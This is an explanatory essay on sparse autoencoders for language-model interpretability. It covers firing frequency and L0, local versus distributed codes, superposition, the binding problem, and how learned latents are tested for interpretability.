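# What a good sparse autoencoder feature should be, and how learned features fall short

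## How a sparse autoencoder works and what firing frequency measures

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train to rewrite the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. They hope each direction stands for something a person can name, such as Arabic script or legal language, so that the active directions give a rough account of what the larger network represents at that moment. The underlying mathematics, sparse dictionary learning, dates from the 1990s. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) brought it to language models. Developers now publish autoencoders for whole model families. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025)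 covers every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, and *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) covers seven Qwen models.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers called an activation vector for each token. In Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model, this vector has 4,096 entries. In some layers, each entry is the output of a single neuron, so an obvious way to interpret the vector is to find out what each neuron responds to.

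The plan mostly fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a neuron in a small language model that fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

One likely cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features (concepts or properties of the input) than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. The overlap causes interference, since a reading along one direction also picks up a little of the features whose directions overlap with it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal case. Two features, each either on or off, share a single dimension. One sets the value to +1 and the other to −1. When only one is on, the sign of the value shows which. When both are on, they cancel, giving the same value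 as when neither is on. If each is on for 1% of inputs, independently of the other, this happens about once in 10,000 inputs. Sharing a dimension therefore causes few errors when features are rarely active, which is the main reason to look for rarely active features.

Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, so they are weaker evidence for it than they may seem. Shi and colleagues point out that if two perpendicular feature directions are rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features, even though the directions are still perpendicular. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still got polysemantic neurons. Whatever causes polysemanticity in a given network, a direction is a better candidate than a neuron for the unit that carries a meaning.

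### The autoencoder

The equations have changed little since 2023. In the form that He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, use for current Qwen models, an activation vector $x$ with $n$ entries passes through an encoder and then a decoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

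Here $f(x)$ has $M$ entries, with $M$ much larger than $n$. Each entry belongs to one latent, the learned unit of the autoencoder. A latent has an encoder direction (its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$) and a decoder direction $d_i$ (its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$). To decide whether latent $i$ fires, the encoder multiplies $x$ entry by entry with the encoder direction, sums the products and adds a bias. The function $\sigma$ then sets the result to zero if it is negative or too small. Whatever remains above zero is the latent's activation $f_i(x)$. The decoder adds up the decoder directions, each scaled by its activation, plus a constant offset:

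$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

The full set of decoder directions is the dictionary, and its width is $M$.

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives the example of the token "Canada", where a model's activation might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". A successful autoencoder would have a latent for each of these directions, and those latents would fire on that token while nearly all the others stayed at zero.

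Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first part is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and its copy. The second is a sparsity term, which grows as more latents fire or as they fire more strongly. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how heavily the sparsity term counts relative to the reconstruction error. With more directions than dimensions, there are infinitely many ways to write the same vector as a sum, and the sparsity term singles one out by favoring sums with few terms.

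No term in the loss measures whether latents are meaningful, so a low loss does not guarantee that they are. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) describes a limiting case in which an infinitely wide autoencoder that uses one latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly, by having a direction for every possible vector, but would be of no interest.

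Researchers set the level of sparsity in four main ways:

- **L1.** The 2023 autoencoders penalise the sum of all activations, which pushes most of them to zero but also shrinks the ones that survive.
- **TopK.** Gao and colleagues drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations on each token.
- **BatchTopK.** *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applies the same budget to a batch of tokens as a whole, so that a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one.
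- **JumpReLU.** Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give each latent a learned threshold below which it stays at zero, and penalise the number of active latents directly.

After training, BatchTopK replaces its ranking with a single global threshold, because otherwise the latents that fire on a token would depend on the other tokens in its batch, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. All of these designs are still in use. *Qwen-Scope* uses TopK, He and colleagues use JumpReLU, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ReLU, BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders with a nested type called Matryoshka.

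### Latents and features

The 2023 papers use the word "feature" both for the autoencoder's learned units and for the concepts that the network represents, which is confusing when the two don't match. Later work, including papers by McDougall and colleagues and by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, calls the learned unit a "latent" and reserves "feature" for the concept. The reason, according to Shi and colleagues, is that the method is meant to establish whether the latents match the model's features.

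A person chooses the number of latents before training begins, so that number does not show how many features the network has. An autoencoder could have a million latents whether the network had a thousand features or a billion. It is also unsettled whether networks really contain features. Bricken and colleagues declined to say whether networks are fundamentally made of features or whether features are only a convenient description applied afterwards, though they thought the reappearance of similar latents in separately trained models favoured the first view.

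### Firing frequency and L0

A latent fires on a token when its activation there is above zero. Its firing frequency, which many papers call density, is the fraction of tokens on which it fires. L0 is the average number of latents that fire per token.

The two quantities count the same events. Imagine a table with a row for each of $N$ tokens and a column for each of $M$ latents, with a 1 wherever a latent fires and a 0 elsewhere. The average row total is L0. The average entry in column $i$ is the firing frequency $p_i$ of latent $i$. Adding up the whole table by rows gives $N \times L_0$, and adding it up by columns gives $N \times (p_1 + \dots + p_M)$, so

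$$L_0 = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{mean firing frequency} = \frac{L_0}{M}.$$

The rule holds however the latents fire together, since it is only a matter of counting.

Two design choices, the L0 and the number of latents, therefore determine the average firing frequency. With an L0 of 50 and 16,384 latents, the mean is 50/16,384, or about 0.31%, so each latent fires on average about 3,050 times per million tokens. With 131,072 latents and the same L0, the mean drops to 0.038%, or about 380 firings. In *Llama Scope* (2024), where all the dictionaries have 50 active latents per token, firing frequencies are lower in the wider dictionaries than in the narrower ones.

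Recent settings span a wide range:

| Autoencoder | Width | L0 | Mean firing frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDougall and colleagues, highest mean | 16,384 | 150 | 0.92% |
| He and colleagues, narrower | 16,384 | 80 | 0.49% |
| He and colleagues, wider | 65,536 | 80 | 0.12% |
| *Qwen-Scope*, narrowest | 32,768 | 50 | 0.15% |
| *Qwen-Scope*, widest | 131,072 | 100 | 0.076% |
| McDougall and colleagues, lowest mean | about 1 million | 10 | 0.001% |

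The averages in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of more than 900 within a single release, so a firing frequency that is ordinary in one autoencoder can be extreme in another.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind observed that a penalty on L0 depends only on the mean firing frequency, not on how the frequencies are spread around it. For example, two autoencoders that each have 16,384 latents and an L0 of 50 incur the same penalty. Every latent in one might fire on 0.31% of tokens, while in the other, 50 latents fire on half of all tokens and the remaining 16,334 fire on 0.15% each. If the frequent latents help with reconstruction, little in training prevents them. But because the firing frequencies sum to L0, an L0 of 50 limits the autoencoder to fewer than 500 latents with a frequency above one tenth, the threshold above which *Dense SAE Latents Are Features,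 Not Bugs* (2025) calls a latent dense.

How often a feature occurs depends on the text, so a latent's firing frequency does too. Arabic script made up 0.13% of tokens in the training data of Bricken and colleagues, so a latent that fired on all Arabic script and nothing else would have fired on 0.13% of tokens. On a collection of Arabic newspapers, the same latent would fire on almost every token. In the original training data, a latent for nouns should fire far more often than a latent for Arabic script, even if both are flawless.

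### Two meanings of "sparse"

"Sparse" can describe a row of the table (the code for one token), meaning that few latents fire on that token, or a column, meaning that the latent fires on few tokens. Older work on feature learning had separate names for these properties. *Towards Understanding Sparse Filtering* (2016) calls the first population sparsity and the second lifetime sparsity.

Sparse codes don't guarantee sparse latents, or vice versa. If the same 50 of 16,384 latents fired on every token and the rest never fired, the code would be sparse, but none of the latents in use would be. If all 16,384 latents fired together on 0.31% of tokens, each latent would be sparse and L0 would still average about 50, but the code would be fully dense on the tokens where they fired. Some earlier methods ruled out both cases by design. *No more meta-parameter tuning in unsupervised sparse feature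 learning* (2014) trained towards a target in which exactly one unit was active on each input and every unit was active equally often.

A basic sparse autoencoder does not limit how often any one latent fires. TopK limits how many latents fire on each input, and an L0 penalty penalizes the total number of activations across all inputs. *Qwen-Scope* says that sparsity encourages each latent to fire only for a narrow subset of inputs. This must be true on average, because L0 (the average number of latents active per input) is tiny compared with the width (the total number of latents), but it isn't guaranteed for any particular latent.

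Ideally, a latent stands for one part of the input, such as a colour or a topic, and combines with other latents to describe the whole. This arrangement is called a semi-local code. The latent should fire on more than a tiny fraction of inputs, but not on most of them. Cunningham and colleagues describe the ideal latent by its content alone, as one that fires only on text corresponding to a single real-world feature. Judging content is slow, but a computer can count firings for a whole dictionary in one pass. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single satisfactory measure of success, did not find one, and came to rely on firing frequency as one of their guides. Using frequency this way assumes that a latent which fires very often or very rarely has probably failed to capture one understandable part of the input. It also assumes that the network's own features fit the ideal described above.

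## Local, semi-local and dense codes

The idea that each unit should stand for one part of the input is older than sparse autoencoders. Neuroscientists and psychologists have long argued about how groups of neurons represent things. In 1989, the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe compared the possible schemes using shapes of different colours. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah drew a different lesson from Thorpe's examples in an informal note, *Distributed Representations* (2023).

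### Four codes for coloured shapes

A hypothetical network takes one object at a time as input. Each object is red, blue, green or yellow, and is a circle, square, triangle or star. All 16 combinations appear equally often. Each unit in the network is either on or off.

A local code has one unit for each whole object, so red circles have one unit and red squares have another. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in a chapter also called *Distributed Representations*, described this as the most straightforward scheme and said it is easy to understand because the network's structure mirrors that of the knowledge. In this example, a local code takes 16 units, and each fires on 1/16 of inputs.

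A semi-local code for four colours and four shapes has one unit for each colour and one for each shape. A red circle turns on the "red" and "circle" units. These eight units are enough to represent all 16 combinations, and each fires on 1/4 of inputs.

A dense code, which Thorpe called highly distributed, gives each of 16 objects an arbitrary pattern over four units, like a four-bit number. A red circle might be 1100 and a red square 0011. Each unit is on in eight of the 16 patterns, so it fires on half of inputs. Learning that the first unit is on leaves eight possible objects, which may have nothing in common.

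Thorpe's semi-distributed code lies between the last two. Adapted to this example, it uses three units, A, B and C, to represent the colours. Green activates A and B, red activates B and C, blue activates A and C, and yellow activates none of them. Three more units represent the shapes in the same way.

| Code | Units | Firing frequency of each unit | Average active units (L0) |
|---|---|---|---|
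| Local | 16 | 1/16 | 1 |
| Semi-local | 8 | 1/4 | 2 |
| Semi-distributed | 6 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Dense | 4 | 1/2 | 2 |

The semi-local and dense codes have the same L0, so we cannot use L0 alone to distinguish a code with meaningful units from a code without them. The local code has the lowest L0, so if an autoencoder has enough latents, a penalty on L0 favors representing whole objects over representing parts.

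Firing frequency separates the semi-local code from the dense one here only because there are four colours and four shapes. With two of each, a "red" unit would fire on half of inputs, just like a unit in a dense code. A latent is usually called dense if it fires on more than a tenth of tokens. By that threshold, all eight units of the semi-local code above would count as dense, even though each has a clear meaning. (Despite the similar names, a dense latent need not belong to a dense code.) Frequency also doesn't show what the units of a four-unit code stand for. There are about 21 trillion ways to assign 16 patterns to 16 objects, and all of them give the same frequencies and the same L0, including the few in which two units encode the colour and the other two encode the shape.

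Rolls and Treves (1990) treated the two meanings of "sparse" as equivalent, provided that the inputs activate neurons evenly across the network. That condition holds in this example but not for real text.

The codes also differ in what a later layer can get out of them. A neuron in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of the units below it, so it matters what a weighted sum and a threshold can pick out:

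- **Local code.** Any set of objects will do. Olah's example is a neuron that fires for black circles and white triangles but not for black triangles or white circles.
- **Semi-local code.** "Red" is easy, but a set like Olah's is impossible. A red circle and a blue square between them turn on "red", "blue", "circle" and "square", and so do a red square and a blue circle. Whatever the weights, the sums for the first pair add up to the same total as the sums for the second, so the first two cannot both be above a threshold while the other two are below it.
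- **Dense code.** Even "red" usually fails. If a red circle is 1100, a red square 0011, a blue circle 1010 and a blue square 0101, the two red patterns add up to 1111 and so do the two blue ones. No weighted sum can put both reds above both blues.

A linear probe (a weighted sum trained to predict some property) can detect a property even when the code has no unit for it. In the local code, a probe could detect "red" by adding up the four units for red objects. Olah does not think this is a reason to credit the code with a "red" feature.

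### Composition and superposition

Olah argues that Thorpe's codes mix two separate strategies, composition and superposition, although they look like steps along one scale from local to distributed, with each step needing fewer units. Composition changes which features the network represents, for example by replacing 16 coloured shapes with eight separate colours and shapes. Superposition keeps the same features but represents them with fewer units than there are features. The dense code represents the local code's 16 whole objects with four units, so it uses superposition without composition. The semi-distributed code uses both, representing eight composable features with six units.

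How widely a representation is spread over neurons is a poor guide to whether a model uses superposition. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes a model with 100 neurons, each of which represents one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. This is superposition because there are more features than neurons, yet each feature is represented by a single neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes the opposite case, in which every neuron helps represent every input but there are no more features than dimensions.

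Olah's argument that the two strategies compete is a matter of counting. Units that are either on or off have $2^m$ possible patterns if there are $m$ of them. Features that can occur in any combination need a separate pattern for each combination, and $n$ features have $2^n$ combinations. So

$$2^n \le 2^m, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad n \le m.$$

Full composition, where features can occur in any combination, allows no more features than units. If only one feature is present at a time, each feature needs only one pattern, so $m$ units can hold up to $2^m$ features. Four units can hold either four features that combine freely or 16 that never occur together, and both options use all 16 patterns. Reading out the 16 features takes a non-linear step.

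Most real features are somewhere in between. Only a few combine at a time, and many exclude each other. In the semi-local code above, the eight units have 256 possible patterns, but single objects use only 16 of them, because nothing is both red and blue. The semi-distributed code needs two fewer units because it exploits those unused patterns.

The savings can be much larger with more features. If there are 1,000 features and at most three are present at once, there are about 167 million possible combinations, and 28 units are enough to give each its own pattern. If all 1,000 features could combine freely, 1,000 units would be needed. The figure of 28 is only a lower limit, because it doesn't account for how hard it is to read the features back. Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering very sparse vectors from few measurements, addresses this problem. Olah concludes from it that,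 when only a fixed number of features can be active together, the number of features in superposition can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

A sparse autoencoder is supposed to turn a semi-distributed code into a semi-local one. If a language model stores composable features in superposition, its neurons form something like the semi-distributed colour code, in which "green" is a direction across A, B and C. The sum A + B − C equals 2 for green and 0 for the other colours. The autoencoder has far more units than the layer it reads, so it has room to give "green" its own latent.

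The counting is more certain than the claim that trained networks are like this. Shi and colleagues note that toy models establish the trade-off, but that nobody has measured how much of a trained model's polysemanticity comes from each of three sources: limited capacity, rotated directions, and redundancy caused by training noise.

### The dispute over the terms

Some psychologists would not accept the term "semi-local code". Page (2017), in *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices, and complementary-learning systems*, defines a localist model relative to a type of entity, such as words or faces. The model must have at least one unit for every familiar entity of that type, and the unit's maximum response must signal that entity. A model either meets this definition or it doesn't, and Page intended it to make the term "semi-localist" meaningless. By his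 definition, the eight-unit code is localist for colours and for shapes, but not for coloured shapes.

*Neural Coding Strategies and Mechanisms of Competition* (Spratling and Johnson, 2004) reaches a similar view through a different argument. It describes a network with one unit for each letter. People would call the code local when the network is shown one letter, because one unit is active, and distributed when it is shown two, because two units are active, although nothing about the network has changed. A network can therefore give a distributed representation of a whole and local representations of its parts at the same time, and the eight-unit code is semi-local in this sense.

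Spratling and Johnson also object to the common practice of calling a code local if people can name what its units mean. By that test, inventing a word for whatever a unit responds to would turn a distributed code into a local one. A latent might likewise look meaningless only because English has no word for what it responds to. Spratling later argued in *Local versus distributed* (2005), a commentary on Page's work, that the terms "local" and "distributed" describe coding strategies poorly and that a better taxonomy might settle some of the disagreements.

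Others divide these codes differently. Coltheart, in *Grandmother cells and the distinction between local and distributed representation*, counts both a unit for one particular hand and a unit for all hands as local representations. Young, Panzeri and Robertson doubted that Page's localist code differs in any useful or testable way from sparse population coding, in which a small share of the neurons represents each stimulus.

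Page's work shows why it is hard to test whether a code is local or distributed. Abbott, Rolls and Tovee had recorded from 14 face-sensitive neurons in macaque monkeys and found that the number of faces they could distinguish from the responses grew exponentially with the number of neurons they used. They concluded that the code was distributed. Page then simulated a localist network on 110 face images and reproduced the pattern. He explained that a unit for his great-aunt would respond fairly strongly to his grandmother, who looked like her, and hardly at all to the wrestler Giant Haystacks, so it would help distinguish those two without representing either. Like L0, the number of distinguishable faces is a statistic about the whole population, and it did not show what single units stood for.

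### The case for parts

The argument for the semi-local code assumes that we want to understand a network by studying its units one at a time. This can work only if each unit keeps its meaning whatever else is active. The "red" unit in the semi-local code means red whether "circle" or "star" is active with it, but the meaning of a unit in the dense code depends on the other three units.

If units keep their meanings, a semi-local code can represent new combinations without any additions. Suppose the network has seen green things and stars, but never a green star. The semi-local code already has a pattern for it, and a person who knows what the two units mean can interpret that pattern the first time it appears. A local code would need a new unit, and a dense code would need a new entry in its list of arbitrary patterns.

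The amount to be learned then grows with the number of parts instead of the number of combinations. With $k$ attributes that each have $v$ values, there are $kv$ parts and $v^k$ combinations. Two attributes with four values each give 8 parts and 16 combinations, while ten such attributes give 40 parts and 1,048,576 combinations. A dense code would need only 20 units to represent all of these combinations, but if the units cannot be understood separately, a person would need a table with a million entries to interpret it. Olah considers this difference between linear and exponential growth critical to any hope of truly understanding neural networks.

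All of this assumes that the network builds its representations by adding up parts, and there is some evidence that it does. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) gave a vision model pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and both together. The model's representation of the combined picture was close to the sum of the other two. The same held for photographs of a dog, a cat and the pair together. In ten further examples, the match was significantly better than a baseline for the model's representations, but not for raw pixels. Analogies also worked. Adding "pink ball" to "elephant" and subtracting "ball" gave roughly the representation of a pink elephant.

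Autoencoders trained on language models do less well. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) reasoned that if latents stand for parts, changing "This is a shovel" to "This is a yellow shovel" should add some latents for yellow and leave the latents for shovel in place. They built 200 such sequences, adding up to five adjectives to a noun, and recorded which latents fired on the noun. Typically, 20% to 60% of the latents that fired on the bare noun stopped firing once adjectives came before it, and the share rose with the number of adjectives. The pattern was broadly similar in models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

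Some loss is unavoidable in TopK autoencoders because they always use the same number of latents, so any latent that switches on for "yellow" must replace another. But Bolik and colleagues also found losses in autoencoders that don't fix the number of active latents. In a toy model whose data they built by adding known directions, sufficiently wide autoencoders came close to the expected result, so the method can achieve it when the data really are sums of parts.

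The losses are harder to interpret. In the middle layers, roughly 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer, so the network had often computed the information before it disappeared from the noun. Of those, about 80% had fallen close to their firing threshold at the noun and only a few had become strongly negative, which looks more like a weakened signal than active suppression. Some of the losses may be correct. A latent for "word directly after *a*" should fire on the shovel in the first sentence and stay off in the second, but the experiment counts that as a failure. Still, it would take a great many such latents to account for losses of up to 60%.

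Two other papers question further steps in the argument. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders fail at compositional generalisation, the handling of new combinations of familiar parts, which a semi-local code should make easy. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) examines whether the effects of latents add up. The decoder sums its directions, but later layers are nonlinear, so two latents may strengthen or cancel each other's influence on what the model does, even when we know what each one means. The paper tests for this by keeping or removing sets of latents, holding everything else in the activation fixed, and comparing the joint effect with the sum of the separate ones.

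### The binding problem

The semi-local code has a more basic problem when the input contains two objects. A red circle with a blue square turns on "red", "blue", "circle" and "square", and so does a blue circle with a red square. The code records which colors and shapes are present but not which belong together. This is the binding problem, and it follows from the same arithmetic that kept a weighted sum from picking out red circles and blue squares.

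The semi-local code is ambiguous for 72 of the 120 possible pairs of different objects in the example, or 60%. In these pairs, the two objects differ in both colour and shape, and each pair activates the same units as one other pair. The local code avoids this because "red circle" and "blue square" have their own units. The dense code is worse, because combining 1100 and 0011 gives 1111, which is the pattern for a third object.

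The additive account from Klindt and colleagues has the same problem. If a pink ball is represented as "pink" plus "ball", then "elephant" plus "pink" plus "ball" represents both an elephant with a pink ball and a pink elephant with a ball. A network whose representations were exact sums could not distinguish the two scenes. The sums they measured were only approximate, so some further component could record which object is pink.

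Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, worked out how to measure such a component. They describe a scene in two ways. The feature code $F$ lists which colours and shapes are present, and the object code $O$ lists which coloured shapes are present. Knowing $O$ is enough to work out $F$, but not the reverse. If $Z$ is the network's representation and $I$ stands for mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another, then the binding information beyond the features is

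$$I(O;Z \mid F) = I(O;Z) - I(F;Z).$$

They tested DINOv2-Large, a vision model that produces one summary token for the whole image and many spatial tokens for its regions. Each image contained 18 objects, in six colours and six shapes, out of a possible 64 objects. They then trained probes to predict which objects were there, and estimated how much of the binding information each probe recovered:

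| What the probe reads | Kind of probe | Binding information recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Summary token | Linear | 0.8% |
| Summary token | Quadratic (multiplies pairs of entries) | 37.9% |
| Summary token | Deep network | 42.4% |
| All spatial tokens | Attention, then quadratic | 94.1% |

The summary token therefore holds a good deal of binding information, but a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, can recover almost none of it. A probe that multiplied a colour reading by a shape reading recovered much of it. Sparse autoencoders' encoders also take weighted sums, then apply a threshold, so a latent for "red circle" on the summary token would probably do little better than the linear probe. Huang and colleagues caution, however, that the model may not use all the information that probes can decode.

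The task is easier for the spatial tokens, since objects in different places mostly fall on different tokens. Language models can separate objects by token too. In "a red circle and a blue square", the vector for "circle" can include "red" without including "blue". An autoencoder that reads one token at a time could then give a correct list of parts for each word, but no single list would include the relations between the words.

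### How networks might bind

In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) note that adding a "duck" vector to a "capybara" vector can represent that a scene contains both animals, but not which one is sitting on the other. They survey proposals for how a network could keep track of such relations and consider how an autoencoder would handle each. Their arguments are largely theoretical and use idealised cases.

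One proposal is to transform each vector before adding it. If $x$ describes the first object and $y$ the second, the network stores

$$r = Ax + By,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are fixed matrices that act as labels for two slots. A red circle in the first slot and a blue square in the second give $A(\text{red}) + A(\text{circle}) + B(\text{blue}) + B(\text{square})$. Swapping the colours now changes the result. The cost is that "red" has two directions, one for each slot, and an autoencoder would probably learn both. Wattenberg and Viégas call these echo features. The eight parts in the example would become 16 latents, each still standing for a part, but a part in a particular role.

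Echo features could mislead anyone who tries to change a model's behaviour. Suppose a layer copies information about the previous word into the current word's representation, so that "toxic" has one direction for the current word and another for the previous word. A probe might detect toxic text well using only the second direction, while the model relies mostly on the first to choose its next word. Removing the direction the probe found would then have little effect on the model's behaviour.

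Another proposal, dating back to Smolensky's work in 1990, is to multiply the vectors. The outer product $xy^{\top}$ is a grid containing every entry of $x$ times every entry of $y$. A red circle becomes the product of "red" and "circle", and a scene is the sum of the products for its objects, which preserves which colour belongs to which shape. But the grid for two vectors of length $n$ has $n^2$ entries, and a network would have to compress it. Every pair of features also has a potential direction, so the four colours and four shapes in the coloured-shape example give 16 directions, one for each coloured shape, which is the local code again. An autoencoder that learned a latent for "red circle" from such a network would correctly reflect the network's own code.

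Thousands of features can form so many pairs that many would be too rare for an autoencoder to learn. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that "inspiring" and "architecture" might each be common enough to learn, while "inspiring architecture" might not be. They hoped for a way to factor learned directions back into their parts. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) applies probes based on Smolensky's construction to this kind of structure. *PolySAE* (2026) keeps the usual encoder, so latents can still stand for parts, but adds terms to the decoder for interactions between latents. The word "administrators" could then be represented by a stem, a suffix and an interaction between them, without a latent of its own.

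It is also possible that networks leave the parts where they are and use references to connect them. A token could carry a pointer to the position of another token, or two tokens could carry matching identifiers. In the identifier scheme, there is a matrix $A_{\text{id}}$ such that tokens $t_1$ and $t_2$ belong together when

$$A_{\text{id}}\,t_1 \approx A_{\text{id}}\,t_2.$$

Experiments on language models offer some support for both kinds of reference. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes three ways a model that has read about a red circle and a blue square might recall the circle's colour. A positional mechanism retrieves the colour from the first group because the circle was in that group. A lexical mechanism finds the group that contains "circle". A reflexive mechanism follows a pointer directly to the word "red", and fails if that word is not in the text.

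Identifiers are the hardest of these to represent with a code made of meaningful parts. Like the number on a cloakroom ticket, an identifier can be arbitrary as long as it matches the one on the corresponding item. The identifier for a red circle could be effectively random and differ from one text to the next, so dictionary learning might find no stable direction to learn. If it did produce a latent that responded to some of these identifiers, a person looking through the inputs that activated it would see no common theme, even though the model needed that information to keep its objects apart.

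## What makes a latent understandable, and how that is tested

A latent can be useful to the network without being intelligible to people, as one for arbitrary identifiers would be, so the two properties need separate tests. Bricken and colleagues set three conditions for a decomposition that would help people interpret a network:

1. People can say when each latent fires, in a description that holds on varied text, including text written to test it.
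2. People can say what each latent does downstream, meaning how later layers and the output change when its activation changes. The answer should fit the description of when it fires.
3. Together, the latents account for a large part of what the layer does.

A dictionary can meet some of these conditions and fail others. For example, a latent might track Arabic script perfectly in a layer whose information about Arabic has no effect on the output, or a hundred flawless latents might leave most of a layer unexplained. Downstream effects are a useful check because the autoencoder trains only on the layer's activations, not on what later layers do with them.

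### Specificity and sensitivity

Suppose someone proposes that a latent stands for Arabic script. Its specificity is the share of the tokens it fires on that really are Arabic. Its sensitivity is the share of Arabic tokens that it fires on. (Statisticians would call the first of these precision and the second recall.)

Both are related to firing frequency. If the latent fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens and Arabic makes up a fraction $q$, the tokens where both happen are a fraction $p \times \text{specificity}$ of the text, and also $q \times \text{sensitivity}$. So

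$$p = q \times \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{\text{specificity}}.$$

A latent with 50% specificity and 50% sensitivity would fire exactly as often as a perfect one, so a firing frequency that matches the concept's is weak evidence that the latent has captured the concept.

Bricken and colleagues found a latent for which Arabic script made up 81% of the tokens it fired on, compared with 0.13% of their training tokens. That share rose from 25% when the latent was barely active to 98% when its activation was above 5. They suggest that weak activations may look inconsistent because the learned direction is at a slight angle to the ideal one. In their one-layer model, strong activations also have larger effects on the output, so errors at weak activations matter less.

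The latent's sensitivity was lower. It did not fire on the Arabic prefix "al-", the equivalent of "the", but another latent fired in exactly those places. The model also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens, and the latent typically fired on the last token while a different latent fired on the first.

To measure both properties at once, Bricken and colleagues built a proxy for Arabic script, a score for how much likelier a piece of text $s$ would be if it were Arabic than in the data as a whole:

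$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic script})}{P(s)}$$

Over 40 million tokens, the latent's activation had a correlation of 0.74 with this proxy. The correlation is below 1 partly because the representation of Arabic script is split among latents. A person can describe the role of each one, but "Arabic script" no longer has a single unit, as it would in a semi-local code, so anyone who monitored only the main latent would miss some Arabic.

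A low correlation can also result from a flawed proxy. A latent for DNA sequences had a correlation of 0.8 with its proxy, and most of the disagreements the researchers inspected involved DNA in a format the proxy did not allow for, such as triplets separated by spaces. A latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, had a correlation of only 0.38, which they attribute mostly to the proxy also counting hexadecimal strings. They chose these latents because simple rules can define the concepts, but most latents, such as one for text about fantasy games, have no such rule.

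The Arabic latent also passed the downstream tests. When the researchers set its activation to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic tokens, and only its predictions of punctuation shared with other scripts improved. When they held the latent's activation at its maximum and gave the model a list of numbers to continue, the model generated text that fitted the Arabic interpretation.

Replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction tests how much of the layer the dictionary explains. With 4,096 latents, this did 21% as much damage to the model's predictions as setting the activations to zero, so the latents are credited with recovering 79% of the layer's contribution. A dictionary of 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%. These figures overstate how much of the layer is understood, because they include the contribution of latents that nobody can interpret.

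### Automated scoring

Bricken and colleagues trusted human judgement more than any metric. One of them, without knowing which were which, scored 162 latents and neurons on a 14-point scale, looking at several ranges of activation for each. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. But a person cannot do this for thousands of latents, so they also had a language model, Claude 2, do the work:

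1. They collected 49 short passages for each latent. Some activated it strongly and some weakly, some were random, and some contained its favourite tokens in other contexts.
2. Claude read the passages, along with the latent's activations on a scale from 0 to 9, and wrote a short explanation of when it fires.
3. In a new conversation, Claude received only the explanation and 60 fresh passages, and predicted the activation on each token.
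4. The score was the rank correlation between the predicted and true activations.

In versions that take less compute, the judge answers yes-or-no questions. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) describe two in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In "detection", the judge says which passages contain a token that activates the latent. In "fuzzing", the judge says whether the tokens marked in each passage are the ones that activate it.

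All of these tests have to use text in which the latent fires far more often than it does in ordinary text. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample would probably contain neither, so it could not show that the latent fires on both. The usual remedy is to choose test passages so that about half activate the latent, but then false alarms make up a much smaller share of the passages an explanation picks out than they would in ordinary text. Suppose an explanation correctly classifies 90% of the passages that activate a latent and 90% of those that don't, and so scores 0.9. If only one passage in a thousand activates the latent in ordinary text, more than 99% of the passages the explanation picks out there will be false alarms.

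Bricken and colleagues tried weighting the test passages by how common they actually are. Many latents' scores then fell close to zero. Under this weighting, even a small rate of false alarms lowered the score, and explanations that almost always predict no activation had an advantage.

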